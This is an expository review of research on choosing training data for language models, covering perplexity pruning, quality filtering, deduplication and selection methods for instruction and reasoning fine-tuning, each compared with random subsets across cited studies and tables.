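Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *When Less is More*, compared three scores with random pruning. Their main score was perplexity, which measures how badly a reference model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p over the tokens)

Here p is the probability that the reference model gave to the actual next token. The second score was EL2N, averaged over tokens. The third was a memorisation score, which is computed by giving a model that has trained on the text 32 tokens of it and measuring the share of the next 32 that it reproduces exactly. This is different from Feldman and Zhang's memorisation score.

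The pool was 7.6 billion tokens of web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive. Rule-based filters had already removed repetitive and toxic pages. Marion and colleagues kept 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the pool, taking the bottom, middle or top of each ranking. They then trained a new model with 124 million parameters on each kept set and measured its perplexity on held-out pages from the same source.

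Pruning by perplexity beat random pruning at every fraction of the data kept. EL2N and memorisation, which take far more compute, only did about as well as random pruning. Keeping the middle of the ranking worked best for perplexity and EL2N, while keeping the least memorised text worked best for memorisation. Keeping the most predictable text gave the worst results. Training on the middle 50% by perplexity lowered test perplexity by 0.97% compared with training on the full pool, and training on the middle 30% lowered it by 0.80%.

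These gains are small. A 1% drop in perplexity lowers the loss by about 0.01, because perplexity is the exponential of the loss. For a model with a loss of 3, about 5% more text would give the same improvement at a scaling exponent of 0.066. Pruning also saved no training compute, since every small model trained for 8,000 steps, which is about 4.4 passes over the full pool or 44 over a tenth of it.

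Part of the gain may come from outside data. The best reference model had 52 billion parameters and was trained on a much larger web dataset. Its rankings led to a test perplexity 2.2% lower than the best result with a 124-million-parameter reference model. A small reference model trained on Wikipedia also gave better rankings than one trained on Common Crawl. Perplexity under such models may measure how clean a text is as well as how hard it is.

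Marion and colleagues repeated the perplexity test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Perplexity again beat random pruning at every fraction of data kept, and its best result was 1.5% better than no pruning. But random pruning sometimes beat no pruning too, which suggests some of these differences are close to the noise between runs. When they fine-tuned the smaller models on six language-understanding tasks, none of the pruning methods was consistently best. Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues later found in *Perplexed by Perplexity* that perplexity pruning with small reference models can improve results on downstream tasks.

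Redrawing the random subset during training also helps in pretraining, though less than it does on images. *Repeated Random Sampling for Minimizing the Time-to-Accuracy of Learning* tests this with GPT-2 on LAMBADA, a benchmark for predicting the last word of a passage. Training on a fixed random tenth of the text gave 43.4% accuracy, compared with 44.4% for a redrawn tenth and 46.6% for the full dataset. The redrawn tenth nearly matched a fixed random 30% (44.6%) at a third of the training cost, $520 against $1,560. The experiment did not include hardness scores.

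### Quality filters and duplicates

Hardness pruning ranks text by how badly a model predicts it. Quality filtering removes text that looks like junk, and deduplication removes copies. Filtering and deduplication can help even if every distinct good example is worth keeping, so their success isn't evidence that hardness scores work.

The main drawback of strict filtering is that the model has to train repeatedly on the little text that remains. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, compared RefinedWeb, a loosely filtered web dataset, with DCLM-baseline, which keeps the 10% of it that a small text classifier rates highest. They trained on the same total number of tokens from each, which meant ten passes over the filtered set and one over RefinedWeb. The filtered set gave better results at every compute budget they tried, provided that they increased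 weight decay, a penalty that pulls the model's weights towards zero.

Doubling the weight decay recovered some, but not all, of the performance lost by repeating data. A 12.6-billion-parameter model scored an average of 0.550 on 22 tasks after one pass over 252 billion distinct filtered tokens. Ten passes over a tenth as much text gave 0.489 with the usual weight decay and 0.523 with twice the usual weight decay. Fang and colleagues expect that, if data were much scarcer than compute, a few passes over the larger dataset would beat many passes over the filtered one.

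*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* had found such a reversal in CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. A widely used filter kept 10% of a pool of 128 million picture–caption pairs. When training used 128 million pairs, counting repeats, filtering raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 points. Beyond about 450 million, the unfiltered pool gave better results, by which point the model trained on filtered data had seen each pair about 35 times. Fang and colleagues repeated the text at most ten times when training their language models, which may be why they did not see the same reversal.

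Fang and colleagues also tested ways to cut 3.8 trillion tokens of DCLM-baseline to 138 billion, about 3.6% of them, by training a 7-billion-parameter model on each selection. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects.

| Selection rule | Average of 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Random documents | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Remove duplicates, then choose at random | 41.7 | 28.5 |
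| Keep or drop each group of duplicates together | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| Highest quality rank, one copy each | 46.1 | 46.0 |

Each document's quality rank was the worse of its ranks by classifier score and by number of copies. Selecting by this rank beat random selection by 1.7 points on the task average and 3.8 points on MMLU while keeping under 4% of the text. On images, hardness scores perform very poorly when so little data is kept.

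Removing duplicates first did worse than plain random selection because, in this dataset, documents with many copies tend to be better. A random draw of 3.6% has about a 31% chance of including at least one copy of a document that appears ten times, compared with 3.6% for a document that appears once. Random selection is therefore more likely to include widely copied documents, but it rarely takes several copies of the same one. Keeping whole groups of duplicates came last because repeats took up much of the selection.

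Filtering can also work across languages. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model Based Data Selection* (2025) reports that filtering with classifiers trained on text embeddings matched its baseline with as little as 15% of the tokens.

### Choosing examples for instruction tuning

Instruction-tuning pools are small enough for a large model to score every example, so researchers have tried many more selection methods on them. Each of the following studies compared several of these methods with random subsets.

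Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on up to 10,000 examples from four pools of 15,000 to 196,000. They tested four selection rules. One keeps the longest answers and another keeps the examples that GPT-3.5 grades highest. DEITA combines a quality grade with variety. The fourth uses IFD, a hardness score:

IFD = (loss on the answer, given the request) ÷ (loss on the answer alone)

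A high value means that reading the request barely helps the model predict the answer.

On AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges which of two answers is better, only DEITA consistently beat random selection. Its lead shrank as the kept set grew from 5,000 to 10,000 examples. On the 15,000-example pool, the IFD rule was the best at 5,000 examples and the worst at 10,000, so a developer who picked a method by testing at the smaller size would have chosen badly for the larger one. Diddee and Ippolito used 300 AlpacaEval prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about three points, and some of these reversals may be noise.

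The margins also didn't hold across tests. Random selection was the worst method on MMLU alone but competitive on an average of seven tasks. Win rates on AlpacaEval hardly correlated with scores on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey verifiable instructions, and with 10,000 examples the methods ranked in nearly opposite orders on the two tests. On LLMBar, which tests whether a model can tell which of two answers follows the instructions, training on the full pool beat training on any subset.

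The scores did contain some information. Diddee and Ippolito also drew random subsets from only the examples that no rule had chosen, and these subsets did worse than the other methods in most tests. An ordinary random subset seems to include enough of the useful examples to perform about as well as one chosen by a rule.

Scoring often cost more than it saved. Renting computers to fine-tune on a full pool cost between $5 and $216. Selecting data with IFD cost two to seven times as much, depending on the pool, and selecting with DEITA cost more than full fine-tuning on three of the four pools.

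### Larger pools, same result

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, worked with pools closer in size to those commercial developers use. They selected 10,000 examples each from OpenHermes 2.5, which has about a million examples, and WildChat, which has 440,000 real conversations. They compared five random subsets with six selection methods that don't need a stronger outside model. The table shows average scores on tests of reasoning, mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following.

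| Pool and model | Random, average | Random, range | Best of six methods | Worst of six methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes, Qwen2-7B | 58.1 | 57.0–59.3 | 59.6 | 54.0 |
| OpenHermes, Llama 3 8B | 53.0 | 51.6–54.0 | 53.5 | 47.6 |
| WildChat, Qwen2-7B | 59.2 | 58.5–59.6 | 60.5 | 53.8 |
| WildChat, Llama 3 8B | 53.4 | 52.8–54.4 | 54.6 | 51.2 |

The best method beat the random average by 0.5 to 1.5 points, and the worst fell short of it by 2 to 5 points. A method no better than a random draw has a one-in-six chance of beating all five random subsets. In 24 comparisons, we would expect about four such wins by luck, and there were five.

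Xia and colleagues also report that no method was significantly better than random selection. That test is weak evidence because it appears to pool benchmarks with scores from about 35% to over 80%, a spread that would make a one-point gain almost impossible to detect.

Choosing the examples with the highest loss gave the worst result on OpenHermes for both models. Clustering the pool first and choosing high-loss examples within each cluster raised the score from 47.6 to 52.5 on Llama 3 and from 54.0 to 57.2 on Qwen2. Both scores were still just below the random average, as was often the case when variety was added for images. Only choosing by length within each cluster clearly beat random selection, and only on Llama 3 (56.2 and 55.5 on the two pools). Long examples contain more tokens, so part of that gain may come from training on more text.

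### Selecting for a known task

The strongest result in favour of selection comes from Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*. They selected from a pool of 5.8 million examples from the sources behind Tülu 2, an instruction dataset from the Allen Institute for AI, and from a 200,000-example sample of that pool. For each of seven tests, they chose 10,000 examples and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on them, then averaged the seven scores.

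Their best method, RDS+, selects examples by relevance to the target task instead of hardness. It starts with a few dozen to a few hundred sample questions from that task. It cycles through these questions, each time adding the pool example whose internal representation in the model is most similar to the question's, until the kept set is full. LESS, a rival method, compares gradients instead of representations.

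| Method | Chosen from 200,000 | Chosen from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| LESS | 44.2 | Not tested |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

The larger pool worsened the results of the hardness scores, presumably because it contains more extreme examples to rank at the top. It raised the average for RDS+ by 4.1 points, and beating the power law requires this kind of improvement. Most of RDS+'s 9.4-point lead over random selection on the larger pool came from AlpacaEval and a set of school mathematics problems.

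Selecting from the middle of the perplexity ranking worked best for pretraining but did worse than random selection here. One likely reason is that Marion and colleagues measured how well their models predicted similar web text, whereas these evaluations test specific skills that only a small share of the pool covers.

Ivison and colleagues also used each selection method to choose one subset for all seven tests. With 326,000 examples, RDS+ scored 50.9, against 47.5 for balanced random selection and 49.5 for the human-curated Tülu 2 mixture. Training on all 5.8 million examples gave about the same score as training on the 6% that RDS+ selected.

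To check whether RDS+ needs sample questions from the tests themselves, they replaced these with questions from other sources. The results were mixed:

| Sample questions | Lead over balanced random, Tülu 2 pool | Lead over balanced random, Tülu 3 pool |
|---|---|---|
| From the seven test tasks | +3.4 | +1.4 |
| From Arena Hard, difficult user requests | +2.9 | −7.4 |
| From WildChat | +0.3 | Not tested |

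Ivison and colleagues take the Arena Hard result on the first pool as a sign that selection generalises to unseen tests. On the second pool, with a newer model (Llama 3.1 8B) and 939,000 examples, selection using the same sample questions did far worse than random selection. The gains therefore depend on having sample questions that resemble the eventual test. This may also explain why LESS did well here but not in the study by Xia and colleagues, who gave it 1,000 random examples from the pool as its target.

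RDS+ also takes a lot of compute relative to fine-tuning when the kept set is small. Ivison and colleagues estimate that scoring an example takes a third of the compute of training on it once. They trained for two epochs, so if examples are of similar length, scoring 5.8 million takes as much compute as fine-tuning on about 970,000. RDS+ became more efficient than random selection only when they kept about 326,000 examples or more.

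*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) compared targeted and random selection on five tasks, keeping 500 to 10,000 examples. Targeted selection usually beat random selection when few examples were kept, but random subsets often matched it as the number grew. LESS was the best method on three of the tasks and RDS+ was best on school mathematics, while random selection was competitive on coding when more examples were kept.

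These rankings changed when Nayak and colleagues used a different pool, Dolci Instruct. On that pool, RDS+ and a simpler embedding method matched or beat LESS, and no way of choosing examples from the similarity scores was consistently best. In some settings, even the strongest methods produced models no better than the original model before fine-tuning, a baseline that many earlier papers leave out.

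Nayak and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much targeted selection can gain over random selection. The term that depends most on the number of examples, B, shrinks as B^(−1/d), where d is the number of dimensions of the representation. With d = 8,192, as in their plots, going from 500 to 10,000 examples lowers that term by less than 0.04%, so it doesn't explain much of what they observed. They note that the effective number of dimensions could be much lower, which would make the term shrink faster. If the pool differs from the target task, part of the limit never shrinks, so random selection need not catch up.

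### Small sets of reasoning examples

Developers also fine-tune models on worked solutions to hard problems, and small curated sets have given striking results there. Two well-known examples are LIMO, with fewer than 1,000 solutions, and s1K, with exactly 1,000. Dohmatob and colleagues use their theory of hard and easy examples to explain such results.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, built s1K from a pool of 59,029 questions with reasoning written by Google's Gemini:

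1. Remove questions with errors or formatting problems, which leaves 51,581.
2. Remove any question that either of two Qwen models can already answer, which leaves 24,496. (One of the two is the model they later fine-tuned.)
3. Choose a subject area at random, then draw a question from it, favouring those with long reasoning.
4. Repeat the draw until the set has 1,000 questions across 50 subject areas.

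The procedure combines hardness, variety and random choice, so it is closer to the mixed methods for images than to keeping only the top-ranked examples. It also doesn't require correct answers, and the researchers' automated grading marked only 53.6% of the solutions in s1K as correct.

Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on s1K, a set of 1,000 curated examples, and tested it on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. The commonly reported scores are 56.7% for the model trained on s1K and 53.3% for the one trained on the full pool of 59,000 examples. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so these scores are 17 and 16 correct answers. The 56.7% also includes a technique that makes the model think for longer when it answers. Without it, the model trained on s1K scored 50.0%, or 15 correct answers. These results support the claim that 1,000 examples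 can come close to 59,000 but not that they are better, and Muennighoff and colleagues say only that the full pool offers no substantial gain.

The comparison with random selection is more favourable to curation. Choosing 1,000 examples at random, only by length, or only for variety lowered the AIME score by about 30% on average. This is probably a relative drop, from 50% to about 35%, or four or five problems, because a fall of 30 points would leave the model no better than before fine-tuning, when it scored 26.7%. At a keep fraction of 1.7%, curation seems to have beaten both a random subset and selection by hardness alone, as measured by length, though on a very small test.

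More data still helps on the hardest questions. DeepSeek trained a model the same size as s1 on about 800,000 reasoning examples, and it scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, 16 points above s1. It led by only 1.3 points on MATH500, an easier set on which both exceed 90%. The extra data may not explain the whole gap, since a different and possibly better model wrote its training solutions. Within a single dataset, *Z1* (2025) reported a benchmark score of 53.1 after fine-tuning on all 107,000 reasoning examples and 50.1 after fine-tuning on a random 64,000.

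Humane, Cudrano and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning*, tried to improve LIMO by removing its least useful examples. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on LIMO and found the MATH500 questions that the model started getting right, and those it started getting wrong. They then estimated how much each training example had contributed to each change:

influence = −(gradient of the loss on the model's answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ (gradient of the loss on the training example)

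H describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. The estimate gives the example's approximate effect without retraining. The best version removed the 10% of examples that contributed least to right answers and most to wrong ones. The table shows accuracy after retraining the same model.

| Kept set | School mathematics (GSM8K) | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All of LIMO | 77.2% | 8.1% |
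| Random 90% | 78.4% | 10.9% |
| Middle perplexity, 90% | 80.5% | 7.8% |
| RDS+, 90% | 80.2% | 8.1% |
| Influence, 90% | 81.1% | 11.6% |

Selecting examples by influence beat random selection by 2.7 points on GSM8K, but on the AMC competition problems the gap was only 2 correct answers out of 320 attempts. Each figure comes from one training run, and the random 90% subset beat the full set on both tests. Removing examples at random shouldn't help much, so differences of a point or two are probably noise. Estimating influence also takes a lot of compute, and Humane and colleagues did not count it.

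No method consistently beat the others when a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, was fine-tuned on the examples chosen with Llama 3. Random selection gave the best score on AIME 2024, and middle perplexity gave the best on AMC 2023. LIMO's makers had already picked questions that the Qwen model could not solve, so a larger and less carefully filtered pool might contain more examples worth removing with influence scores.
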